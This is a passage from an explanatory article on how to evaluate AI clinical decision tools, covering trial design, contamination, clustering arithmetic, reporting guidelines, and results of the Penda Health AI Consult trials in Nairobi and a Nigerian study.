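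The same thing happens when the doctor leaves out a fact. In the consultation described at the start, the doctor asked about antibiotics without mentioning warfarin. Three more models given the same question would probably approve clarithromycin too, and the doctor would then have their approval as well as a fluent answer. The old if-then rule is a better check for this kind of error than any number of language models, because it reads the patient's drug list.

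The checkers have different makers, but they may be even less independent than that suggests. The trial registration by Qazi and colleagues lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 as the planned checking models, so one of the three was to rate advice from its own model. Averaging the ratings can also hide a useful warning. If two models rate a dangerous recommendation 95 and 90 out of 100 and the third gives it 40, the average is still 75. Showing the lowest rating would preserve the warning but cause more false alarms.

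False alarms are likely to be much more common in a clinic than in the trial, where half the recommendations were wrong. This table shows an imaginary light that turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and, mistakenly, for 20% of correct ones:

| Per 1,000 recommendations | Half are wrong | One in ten is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Red light, advice wrong | 400 | 80 |
| Red light, advice correct | 100 | 180 |
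| Share of red lights that are justified | 80% | 31% |
| Green light, advice wrong | 100 | 20 |

With the more accurate tool, about seven in ten red lights would appear beside correct advice. Doctors would reject good recommendations if they obeyed these lights, and lose the protection if they learned to ignore them. Reading a light takes only a second, but checking the advice after a red one could take minutes, and most of those checks would find nothing wrong.

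### Training and feedback

Training takes clinicians hours once, instead of seconds with every patient, but the evidence that it helps is weak. The 20-hour course that physicians took before Qazi's earlier trial did not stop wrong advice from lowering their scores. In Jackson's review, teaching clinicians about AI did not change how much they trusted it. In studies that tested whether clinicians who knew more about AI made better decisions with it, the extra knowledge had either no effect or a harmful one.

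Practice with the tools may help a little. In Goh's diagnostic trial, physicians who used language models more than once a month scored 5 points higher with GPT-4 than without it, while the rest scored 0.5 points lower. But the 95% intervals for these effects (−7 to 16 and −8 to 7) overlap substantially, so the difference between the groups could easily be chance.

Most courses explain how a tool works in general, but to judge a particular answer, clinicians may need to know when the tool has been right and wrong on patients like theirs. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 studies in an earlier meta-analysis, which had found that human–AI teams did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. It argues that this finding was too pessimistic because most of the experiments lacked features that help people learn. Participants who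 never find out which answers were right can't learn when to overrule the AI.

None of the 45 studies in Jackson's review gave clinicians feedback on their performance with AI, and only one followed how their decisions changed over time. A hospital could provide such feedback if its software recorded the clinician's first answer, the tool's advice and the final decision, then added the confirmed diagnosis later. Each clinician could then see how often they had rejected correct advice and followed wrong advice. This information would better justify the extra minute or so it takes to record a first answer. But a single doctor might see only a few wrong recommendations a year, so the feedback would have to combine many doctors' cases or use practice cases with planted errors.

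### Which design choices have consistent support?

None of the interface features in Jackson's review has consistent support. The two most reliable findings were that clinicians' existing attitudes to AI predicted how often they accepted its advice (10 of 11 studies) and that wrong advice made them less accurate (9 of 10). A hospital can't change either by adding an interface feature. The second finding suggests that it is safer to make the tool more accurate than to rely on clinicians to catch its errors.

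Some evidence supports narrower choices. Explaining a particular patient's result worked better than describing in general how the software works, improving performance in one study and agreement with the AI in another. In a third study, clinicians agreed more often with instructions, such as "call the emergency services", than with descriptions, such as "high risk of violence". Changing the wording takes no extra time, but greater agreement is an improvement only when the advice is right, so descriptions may be safer for a tool that makes many errors.

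Dividing work between people and AI looks promising in other fields. Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. For instance, pharmacists could check doses while software searched the record for interacting drugs. The finding comes from comparing experiments that differed in many other ways, so it still needs to be tested in a trial.

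Nearly all of this evidence comes from short experiments. Only two of Jackson's 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, and only three tested language models. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 140 studies, found that most reported a benefit from combining clinicians and AI, but they usually measured performance on a single task over a short time. Few could show whether better answers led to better care.

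## Which study designs can show that a tool improves care?

A tool improves care if patients do better with it than they would have without it. Nobody can treat the same patient both ways, so researchers compare patients treated with the tool to a comparison group treated without it. Study designs differ mainly in how well the comparison group shows what would have happened to the first group without the tool.

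| Design | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Vignette or reader study | Whether advice changes decisions on written or stored cases | No patient's care changes, and wrong advice is often more common than in practice |
| Before-and-after comparison | Whether results changed after launch | Other changes made at the same time look like effects of the tool |
| Stepped introduction across sites | Whether each site changed when it got the tool, compared with sites still waiting | General trends, or differences between early and late sites, look like effects of the tool |
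| Randomising patients | Whether patients do better when clinicians see advice about them | Clinicians may apply what the tool taught them to control patients |
| Randomising clinicians or clinics | Whether patients do better when their clinician or clinic has the tool | It takes many more patients, and a handful of clinics can differ by chance |

Vignette and reader studies are a good way to measure how often clinicians accept correct advice and reject wrong advice, but they can't show whether better decisions lead to better health.

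### Comparisons without random assignment

If a hospital compares sepsis death rates in the year before and the year after it launches an alert, the difference may reflect other changes, such as hiring more nurses or adopting a new antibiotic policy. The alert can also change which patients are counted as having sepsis. Suppose 20 of 100 patients diagnosed with sepsis die in the year before. The next year, the alert leads staff to diagnose another 25 milder cases, in people who would have survived anyway. Now 20 of 125 die, so the death rate falls from 20% to 16% even though the alert saved nobody.

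Introducing the tool at different sites on different dates gives a better comparison, because sites still waiting for it show what would have happened without it in the same months. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, describe an American study of this kind of a deterioration warning in 19 hospitals. Deaths within 30 days of an alert were 16% lower where the warning was in use (95% interval 10% to 22%). But the order of introduction was not random, and hospitals that volunteer early may be improving faster in other ways. In a stepped-wedge trial, researchers randomize the order. This design suits a hospital group that plans to install the tool everywhere, because every site still gets it.

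Study design seems to affect whether a study reports fewer deaths. Taj and colleagues found nine studies, six of them randomised, in which clinicians used AI decision support in general adult medicine. All three non-randomised studies reported fewer deaths, compared with one of the six randomised studies. One of the non-randomised studies compared patients according to how clinicians had responded to a sepsis alert. A quick response may save lives, but it may also be more common on well-staffed wards, where patients would do better with or without the alert.

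### Contamination

Randomising patients is the simplest way to make the groups comparable. Taj and colleagues include a trial in which 598 emergency patients with sepsis were randomly assigned to a control group or to a group where staff received an AI warning and a pharmacist received an automatic message. Patients in the warning group waited 2.3 hours for antibiotics, and those in the control group waited 3.0 hours.

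The same clinicians usually treat both groups, which causes a problem called contamination. If a chat tool reminds a doctor to check kidney function before prescribing a certain drug, she will probably remember to do so with her next patient, even if that patient is in the control group. This makes the control group's care more like the tool group's, so the trial underestimates the tool's effect.

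Researchers can prevent contamination between trial arms with a cluster-randomised trial, which allocates groups, such as clinics or all patients of one clinician, instead of individual patients. *Computer-Based Driving in Dementia Decision Tool With Mail Support* reports a trial that randomised physicians for this reason. The British trial reported in *Improving Musculoskeletal Care Quality With a Web-Based Clinical Decision Support System* randomised 19 general practices because every clinician in a practice could open the software once it was installed. Contamination matters less when the advice concerns only one image. The MASAI researchers could randomise individual women because a radiologist learns little about one mammogram from a mark on another.

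The amount of contamination is hard to predict. *Collaborative Depression Trial (CADET)* tested for it in a pilot of a new way of organising depression care. The pilot compared control patients whose practices gave the new care to other patients with control patients whose practices didn't provide it. The first group did better, which the paper interpreted as evidence of substantial contamination. But the 95% interval for the difference included zero, so the difference could have been due to chance.

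### The price of clustering

Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, partly because the clinician treats them in similar ways. The 90th patient of one doctor therefore adds less information than the first patient of another. The intraclass correlation measures this similarity as the share of all variation in the outcome that lies between clinicians. The design effect is the factor by which clustering increases the necessary sample:

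design effect = 1 + (patients per clinician − 1) × intraclass correlation

With 90 patients per clinician and an intraclass correlation of 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 89 × 0.01 = 1.89, so a trial that randomizes clinicians needs nearly twice as many patients as one that randomizes patients individually.

Suppose researchers want to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5%. Without clustering, the number of patients in each arm is approximately

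n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% limit on false positives, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. This gives 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) / 0.000025, or about 10,800 patients per arm. After clustering it is 10,800 × 1.89, or about 20,400. At 90 patients each, the trial needs about 450 clinicians in total.

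Adding more patients per clinician soon adds little information. If outcomes among the same clinician's patients have a correlation of 0.01, those patients provide less information than 100 unrelated patients, however many the clinician sees. Researchers who can afford a bigger trial should therefore usually recruit more clinicians.

Clustering isn't always worth the extra patients it requires. If control patients receive 30% of the tool's benefit through contamination, the difference between the groups shrinks to 70% of its true size. Detecting it takes about 1/0.7² = 2.04 times as many patients, slightly more than clustering would require here. At 20% contamination, the factor is only 1.56. *Evaluation of a decision aid for prenatal testing of fetal abnormalities* cites a rule of thumb consistent with this, that clustering is justified when the risk of contamination exceeds 30%. A larger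 sample makes the diluted difference detectable, but the trial would still underestimate the tool's benefit.

As a compromise, researchers in the surgical trial that *Enhanced PeriOperative Care and Health protection programme* describes randomised days at each hospital, so that a team treated everyone the same way on a given day. This would work less well for a tool whose advice doctors remember the next day. *From assessment to improvement of elderly care in general practice* considers another compromise, randomising the advice, so that each doctor gets help with a random selection of clinical rules and acts as a control for the remaining rules. This would give the trial more power because it has only six health centres but more than 18 rules. However, the tool's advice must divide neatly into separate rules, and a chat tool's advice does not.

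### Why rare outcomes are so hard to study

The sample grows roughly in proportion to the rarity of the outcome. In this table the tool always prevents a quarter of the bad outcomes, and the design effect stays at 1.89:

| Rate without the tool | Rate with the tool | Patients per arm, no clustering | Patients per arm, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 900 | 1,700 |
| 2.0% | 1.5% | 10,800 | 20,400 |
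| 0.20% | 0.15% | 110,000 | 207,000 |

One trial showed an effect at the middle level, but only narrowly. It tested software that looks for a weak heartbeat in electrocardiograms, the electrical recordings of the heart, in 22,641 patients at 45 American primary care sites. According to Taj and colleagues, clinicians newly diagnosed the problem in 2.1% of patients with the software and 1.6% without it. The 95% interval for the odds ratio was 1.01 to 1.61, so its lower end was just above 1, which would mean no effect.

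Even a very large trial can be inconclusive. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) lists a British cluster trial of AI stethoscopes that included 1.55 million patients. The rate of new heart failure diagnoses in the stethoscope group was 0.94 times the control rate, with an interval of 0.86 to 1.02, so the result is compatible with anything from 14% fewer diagnoses to 2% more.

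Deaths and serious injuries from bad advice are rare in most clinics, so a trial of one tool will seldom be large enough to measure them. Researchers can study sicker patients, count several kinds of serious event together or pool trials. When Ong and colleagues pooled trials of image-based decision support, patients had 26% fewer major cardiovascular events (95% interval 4% to 42%). The team rated the certainty of evidence across its outcomes as low or very low, partly because many of the trials had weaknesses.

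### Which outcome, and who judges it

A process outcome is usually more common than a patient outcome and appears sooner, so a small trial can detect a change in it. Such a change is good evidence that a tool improves care when other trials have already shown that the process helps patients. If a drug is known to prevent strokes, a tool that gets it to more of the right people probably prevents strokes too. The evidence is weaker for a tool that finds more disease, because some of the extra cases may be too mild to benefit from treatment.

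Researchers often measure only the process of care, even when they have enough patients to measure effects on health. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 review of 20 studies, found none that measured patients' health, although one had enrolled 30,405 people. Among the 34 FDA-authorised devices with registered trials, Lunde found that the main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure for 28, a process measure for three and patients' health for three.

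Studies need to measure safety separately, because a tool can help most patients while harming a few. Wilhelm, Steckelberg and Rebitschek (2024), in *Benefits and harms associated with the use of AI-related algorithmic decision-making systems*, reviewed 19 studies with patient outcomes, and only eight reported on adverse events. None of the eight found an increase, but the median study had 243 patients, or about 120 with the tool. If none of 120 patients suffers a particular harm, its true rate could still be about 3/120, or 2.5%, which would be alarming for a serious injury.

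Researchers should also count time and cost for everyone involved. A tool may save a doctor two minutes per visit but take a nurse three extra minutes to check false alarms. Five of the 20 imaging studies included a cost analysis, but each analysis projected the savings instead of measuring them.

Clinicians know whether they are seeing advice, so researchers can rarely blind them to it. *The Analytical Framework of Clinical Trials Evaluating Clinical Outcomes* cites a review of 39 AI trials in which only 10.3% achieved double blinding, where neither patients nor staff know who is in which group. But researchers can often blind the people who judge the outcome. This matters little if the outcome is death, but a great deal if it is whether a treatment failed or a diagnosis was reasonable. Wilhelm and colleagues had concerns about how the outcome was measured in 10 of 18 randomised trials,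 more than for any other source of bias. Judges who read medical notes may recognise a language model's phrasing, so researchers should remove such clues first.

### How to build automation bias into a trial

A trial can show a benefit on average while automation bias harms the patients who get wrong advice. Suppose a tool gives correct advice for 95% of patients and cuts their rate of treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.4%. For the other 5%, its wrong advice raises the rate from 2.0% to 3.4%. The overall rate falls from 2.0% to 1.5% (0.95 × 1.4% + 0.05 × 3.4%), so the trial shows a benefit, but the overall rate doesn't reveal the harm to the 5% who got wrong advice.

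To detect automation bias, researchers need a record of what the tool advised, when the clinician saw the advice and what the clinician did next. Recording the clinician's own opinion before the advice appears would be even better, though asking for it changes how clinicians work. In the dementia trial, physicians had to give a reason whenever they disagreed with the tool. This produces useful data, but it also makes disagreeing more work than agreeing, which could increase automation bias.

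The software should also run in the control group with its advice hidden, as in a silent trial. Independent experts can then judge the advice in both groups without knowing which group a patient was in or what the clinician decided. They should review a random sample, because reviewing only disagreements would miss every case in which the clinician accepted wrong advice. Among patients for whom the advice was wrong, those whose clinicians saw it can be fairly compared with those whose clinicians did not, because only chance determined whether the advice was shown. The same method works for omission errors, using patients for whom the tool should have raised an alert but didn't. If a tool gives repeated advice, the comparison should use only its first output, because the clinician's response can change the later ones.

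Even a large trial has few such cases. With 20,400 patients per arm, the example above gives 1,020 wrong recommendations in each arm, and treatment then fails in about 35 of those cases with the tool and 20 without it. That difference is close to the limit of what chance could produce. Clinicians follow wrong advice much more often than treatment fails, so researchers can measure how often they follow it with far fewer patients.

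### What the reporting guidelines ask for

Reporting guidelines are checklists of what researchers should disclose. They don't make a weak design any stronger, but they give readers a chance to notice the weakness. Different guidelines apply as a tool moves from development to trials:

- TRIPOD+AI, which Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) published in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, is for studies that build or validate a prediction model.
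- STARD-AI is for studies of diagnostic accuracy. Sounderajah, Guni and Liu (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, set out its minimum criteria.
- DECIDE-AI is for the first small studies in live care, before a large trial. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, in *Reporting guideline for the early-stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, argue for testing in steps because users and their surroundings affect how well a tool works. The checklist, which *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces, has 17 items specific to AI, including who will use the tool and where it fits into care.
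- SPIRIT-AI is for the protocol, the plan that researchers write before a trial. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, it requires a description of the system, the workflow and the handling of inputs and outputs.
- CONSORT-AI is for the report of a finished randomised trial. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020) presented it in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*. It asks for the software version, how researchers dealt with poor-quality inputs, what skills users needed, how the output contributed to decisions, and an analysis of the tool's errors.

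Further reporting checklists apply to studies of language models. TRIPOD-LLM covers their development and evaluation, including prompts and updates. CHART, from *Reporting guideline for chatbot health advice studies* (2025), covers studies of how well chatbots summarise evidence and give health advice. *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (2026) covers medical research on these models more broadly.

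CONSORT-AI predates ChatGPT and fits language models imperfectly. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, point out that its requirements suit inputs such as scans, whose quality researchers can define in advance. A chat tool's input is whatever the user types. CONSORT-AI also has no item for the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape every answer, and only 27% of the reports reviewed in the paper included it.

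### How many studies meet these standards

Very few studies of language models are randomised trials with patients. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) found 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Of these, 1,857 used simulated scenarios, 1,704 used exam-style tasks and 1,048 used real patient data. Only 19 of the studies with real patient data were prospective randomised trials, which is 0.4% of all the studies. Chen's team used language models to sort the studies, so the counts may contain some errors, but not enough to change the conclusion that such trials are rare.

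Ko and colleagues counted 73 randomised trials of generative AI up to April 2026. Their total is higher partly because it includes trials that used written cases, which made up 23% of the reports. The median trial had 100 participants. Only 14 of the 74 reports concerned clinical decision support, and nine cited CONSORT-AI. Only 23% of reports fully described the software version, and none fully explained how the researchers handled poor-quality inputs. Only 36.5% analysed errors, and without that analysis readers can't tell how clinicians responded to wrong advice.

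Most AI trials report success. Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, counted positive results in 40 of 54 randomised trials, of which only four were cluster trials. Ong and colleagues found positive results in 22 of 31 heart trials, mostly for process outcomes, and judged only seven trials to be at low risk of bias. These proportions are weak evidence of how often AI helps patients, because researchers may leave disappointing trials unpublished and process outcomes are easier to improve than health.

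### Does every tool need a randomised trial?

Many researchers want far more randomised trials. *Viewpoint*, in Becker's Hospital Review, summarises a 2026 *Nature Medicine* article in which Jenna Wiens and Anna Goldenberg call for more trials that measure outcomes that matter to patients, and for monitoring after launch. Lunde compares AI tools with new drugs, which normally need large trials before doctors can prescribe them. In *The Paradox of Medical AI Implementation*, Topol contrasts the many trials of image-reading AI with the lack of evidence for generative AI, which doctors are using anyway.

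The best argument for requiring a trial is that earlier tests have poorly predicted what happens when clinicians use a tool. In Goh's diagnostic trial, for example, GPT-4 did very well alone but barely helped the physicians. A trial also measures effects that nobody thought to look for, such as extra tests or slower visits. It is easiest to run before a hospital depends on the tool, and it can be fairly cheap if the hospital already plans to introduce the tool in stages and only has to randomise the order.

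The best argument against requiring a trial for every tool is that it would be impossible, and often pointless. If each of the 1,614 entries on the FDA's list needed a trial with 40,800 patients, the trials would need about 66 million people. Many tools do something whose value is already clear, such as warning about a well-known drug interaction, or make errors that a clinician can spot at once. Patients would also go without useful tools while the trials ran.

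Language models also change faster than researchers can test them. The musculoskeletal trial recruited its first practices in February 2023 and finished its analysis in May 2025. A company could replace a language model several times in those 27 months. Ko and colleagues note that a commercial model may not still exist in the form that researchers tested.

Frequent updates to a tool are a weaker argument against trials than they seem, because they also make benchmark scores and local validation out of date. Some of what a trial tests also stays the same after an update, such as when the advice appears, who sees it and what they can do about it. Researchers could keep a trial running and add each new version as another arm. But they can't assume that a more accurate version is at least as safe as the one they tested, because clinicians may check it less.

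The argument about low-risk uses is stronger, if someone has assessed the risk of the whole task and not just of the software. In the consultation described at the start, a dangerous plan went unchallenged because a note-taking program left out information. A trial is hardest to replace when wrong advice could cause serious harm, clinicians can't easily check it, and no earlier research links the tool's process outcome to patients' health. Chat tools that advise on diagnosis and treatment often meet all three conditions, so the studies of such tools with real patients in Kenya and Nigeria are especially valuable.

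## What happened when language-model tools were tested with real patients?

Penda Health, a private network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested a language-model tool called AI Consult in two large studies. Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns. Clinical officers treat everything from coughs to chest pain, often with no senior colleague to ask. The tool's advice could therefore help them a great deal, but they might find it hard to recognise when the advice is bad.

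### How AI Consult works

The first version waited for officers to press a button, and they used it in only about 60% of visits, according to Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. The current version reads the notes in the background. Whenever an officer finishes typing in an important field, such as the history, the diagnosis or the drugs, the record software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI first released in 2024. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds:

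- Green is a tick, which means that the model found nothing to worry about.
- Yellow is a bell for a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore.
- Red is a pop-up about a serious safety problem. The officer has to acknowledge it before continuing, but can leave the plan unchanged.

Penda first ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Penda also added the green tick late in the process. Before that, officers sat waiting in case a warning was coming.

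Officers write down their own plan before they see any comment on it. The model has access only to the notes, so if an officer never asks about a symptom, AI Consult can at best flag that the history seems incomplete.

### The first Penda study

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. For the other officers, the software ran with its output hidden. Korom and colleagues compared about 40,000 visits by 106 officers. A panel of 108 physicians read the notes from 5,666 of these visits and looked for errors, without knowing which officers had the tool. After a month in which officers got used to it, the differences were:

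| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 22% to 41% |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 1% to 19% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% |

Korom and colleagues also calculated that the tool prevented one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. Combined with the percentages above, this means that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, while the panel still found treatment errors in about 49% of visits with the tool, down from about 57%.

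When two panel members rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained a treatment error only somewhat more often than chance (a score of 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Because they didn't know which clinicians had the tool, their disagreements probably made a real difference harder to see rather than creating a false one.

The reliance on notes is a bigger problem. By the end of the study, officers with AI Consult were writing about 600 characters per note, compared with 490 for officers without it. A reader may find fewer faults in a fuller note even if the patient received the same care. Language models that rated the visits found a larger drop in treatment errors than physicians did, with GPT-4.1 finding a 22% drop. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because AI Consult had been nudging officers towards notes that a language model would rate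 highly.

The authors worked for Penda, OpenAI or the county government. OpenAI made the underlying model, paid for the study, selected the physicians on the panel and took part in the analysis. These ties are a good reason to want a second study by other people, though they don't make the findings wrong.

### Getting officers to act on the alerts

In the first month, officers with AI Consult barely responded to it. They finished 35% to 40% of visits with a red alert unresolved, about the same as officers who couldn't see the alerts, and the reduction in treatment errors was only 4% (95% interval −3% to 11%). Penda then coached officers individually and showed each one how often they left alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

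This is encouraging evidence that managers can reduce under-reliance. But the campaign rewarded officers for clearing red alerts, whether or not the alerts were right, so it may also have increased automation bias. Korom and colleagues don't report how often officers gave up a correct plan to clear a mistaken alert.

Among officers with the tool, the share of visits in which the first check produced a red alert also fell over time, from 45% to 35%. The officers were probably learning both to practice better medicine and to write notes in a way that avoided red alerts.

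None of this clearly changed how patients felt. In phone calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI Consult group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. Only about 39% of patients answered. Whether patients later sought care elsewhere was also a doubtful guide to quality. Those given drugs that the panel considered inappropriate were less likely to do so (7.9% compared with 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they came for.

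Staff filed 12 safety reports, including one death in each group. AI Consult produced red alerts in both cases. In one, the software hid its output from the officer. In the other, which involved an infant with low oxygen, the alerts may not have appeared reliably on the screen. In three more reports, the officer had the tool but it did not suggest a safer option, for example when an officer prescribed a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy. Gaps like these can lead to omission errors.

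### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the second study, which began on 22 April 2025, four days after the first ended. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical guidance but had no part in the design or analysis. Two authors held stock options in Penda.

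The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing unplanned hospital or emergency care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants who didn't know the patient's group phoned on days 3 and 14. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians then judged each reported event, also without knowing the group.

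Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08), so the trial didn't show that the tool prevents treatment failure. The interval is compatible with both a sizeable benefit and a slight harm.

### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

More patients failed treatment with the tool, yet an odds ratio below 1 favours the tool. Both results can be correct, because the two groups of patients were spread very unevenly across the clinics. These four had some of the largest imbalances:

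| Clinic | Patients with AI Consult | Patients without it |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | 1,088 | 401 |
| Kawangware | 329 | 24 |
| Pipeline | 90 | 585 |
| Umoja 1 | 310 | 723 |

If treatment fails more often at Zimmerman than at Pipeline, for reasons such as sicker patients, the AI Consult group starts at a disadvantage. An imaginary trial with two clinics shows how this can reverse the result:

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
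|---|---|---|
| High-risk clinic | 30 of 1,000 fail (3.0%) | 16 of 400 fail (4.0%) |
| Low-risk clinic | 3 of 400 fail (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 fail (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 fail (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 fail (1.9%) |

The tool cuts failures by a quarter in each clinic, but the combined failure rate is higher with the tool because most patients treated with it attended the high-risk clinic. This is called Simpson's paradox. The analysis by Agweyu and colleagues allows for differences between clinics and between officers, so it mostly compares officers in the same place, which is fairer.

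Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal or give failure rates for each clinic, so the uneven spread is a likely but unproven explanation. The raw difference is also only eight patients, and the researchers lost touch with 61 patients in the AI Consult group and 29 in the control group.

The estimates for individual clinics favoured the tool in 14 of 16, but this count is weak support on its own. Each clinic had too few failures for a reliable separate estimate, so the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. If that average favours the tool, most of the clinics' estimates will too.

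### Why the trial could have missed a benefit

Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from a tool that only comments on the officer's plan. Detecting a reduction of a quarter would take roughly four times as many patients, based on the arithmetic in the previous section. Their best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

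Exposure to the tool probably contaminated the control group as well. More than half of the officers in the first study had used AI Consult for up to eleven weeks, and the trial began in the same clinics four days later. Unless the trial's groups happened to match those in the first study, some control officers had recently learned from the tool how to avoid its alerts. A software error also briefly gave some control officers access to the tool during the trial.

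Some improvements in care would also have had little effect on the outcome. Most people who visit a clinic with a cough or an upset stomach recover whatever the officer does, and untreated high blood pressure rarely causes trouble within 14 days. Penda regularly audited its officers before they had the tool, so they had less room to improve than officers in a clinic without audits.

### Better notes, similar prescribing

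The expert panel also read notes from 2,000 visits. Notes from officers with AI Consult were more likely to get a good rating for the diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74, 95% interval 1.28 to 2.36) and for the treatment plan (1.71, 1.25 to 2.34). These results agree with the first study's, and this time OpenAI didn't choose the reviewers.

However, the gains mostly disappeared when the researchers counted specific actions. Officers with and without the tool were about equally likely to use antibiotics correctly in patients with a fever, to prescribe malaria drugs wrongly, to diagnose high blood pressure and to refer malnourished children. Some of these groups were small. Only 59 patients received a malaria drug, for instance, so the trial could have missed real differences there. But the comparison for high blood pressure included about 5,600 adults. Officers with the tool made new diagnoses in 4.7%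 of adults, compared with 5.5% for officers without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

Spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient with AI Consult. Running the language model cost about 4 cents, not including the cost of building and maintaining the software.

The article calls the tool safe, which slightly overstates its evidence. Reviewers linked none of the 33 serious adverse events to AI Consult. Fourteen patients in the AI Consult group died or went to hospital, compared with 17 in the control group. But the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.30 to 1.94, so the result is compatible with the tool nearly doubling the odds of such events. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

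### What officers did with 1,000 red alerts

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and how the officers responded. It judged 91.8% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4.0% neutral, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of their decisions about the advice unjustified.

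The article gives these totals separately, but the counts in its flow diagram fit together in a way that suggests how they combine:

| Panel's view of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe | 180 | 532 | 206 | 918 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Unsafe to some degree | 9 | 16 | 17 | 42 |

Under-reliance was far more common than over-reliance. Officers rejected safe advice 206 times and fully or partly followed unsafe advice 25 times. In 701 of the 716 decisions that the panel called unjustified, officers followed the advice only partly or not at all.

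The rates are less reassuring than the counts. Officers fully followed 21% of the unsafe advice and 20% of the safe advice, so full acceptance didn't indicate that the advice was safe. They rejected 40% of the unsafe advice and 22% of the safe advice, which suggests some ability to tell the two apart. But there were only 42 unsafe alerts, so the true rejection rate for unsafe advice could be anywhere from about 27% to 56%. In the terms used earlier, officers had low adoption of correct advice and mediocre resistance to wrong advice, though these rates only approximate those measures because the panel didn't report whether the officer's original plan was right.

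Following every alert would have been better than what the officers did, if the panel was right and the unsafe advice was not much more dangerous than the omissions. But officers may have had reasons they didn't record, such as a patient refusing a test or being unable to pay for it. The panel also knew the AI's advice when it judged the officers, and may have anchored on it.

The review is also limited to red alerts, so it excludes any case where AI Consult showed a green tick beside a dangerous plan. The trial therefore gives some idea of how often officers make commission errors, but almost none of how often they make omission errors.

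Switching from GPT-4o to a newer model might change little on its own, even if the advice would probably be better, because the panel already found most of the advice acceptable and officers often didn't act on it.

### The Nigerian study

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, checked a language model's advice against a physician's examination of each patient rather than against notes. In Kano, in northern Nigeria, a community health worker with a three-year diploma examined the patient, wrote a care plan, received the model's feedback and revised the plan. A physician at the clinic who had not seen either version then examined and treated the same patient, so neither version affected the patient's care.

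Afterwards the physician rated both plans without being told which was which. The study covered 660 visits, but because of a software error, physicians in the early weeks always saw the original plan first. The ratings therefore come from the 491 later visits, in which the order was random.

Health workers using the tool changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and their diagnoses for 41%. After 95% of visits, they said it had helped them provide better care. The physicians mostly disagreed, finding an error in 64% of the original plans and 63% of the revised ones. The share of plans that omitted a needed drug fell by 2.5 percentage points from 38%, but the revised plans included more tests that the physicians considered useless.

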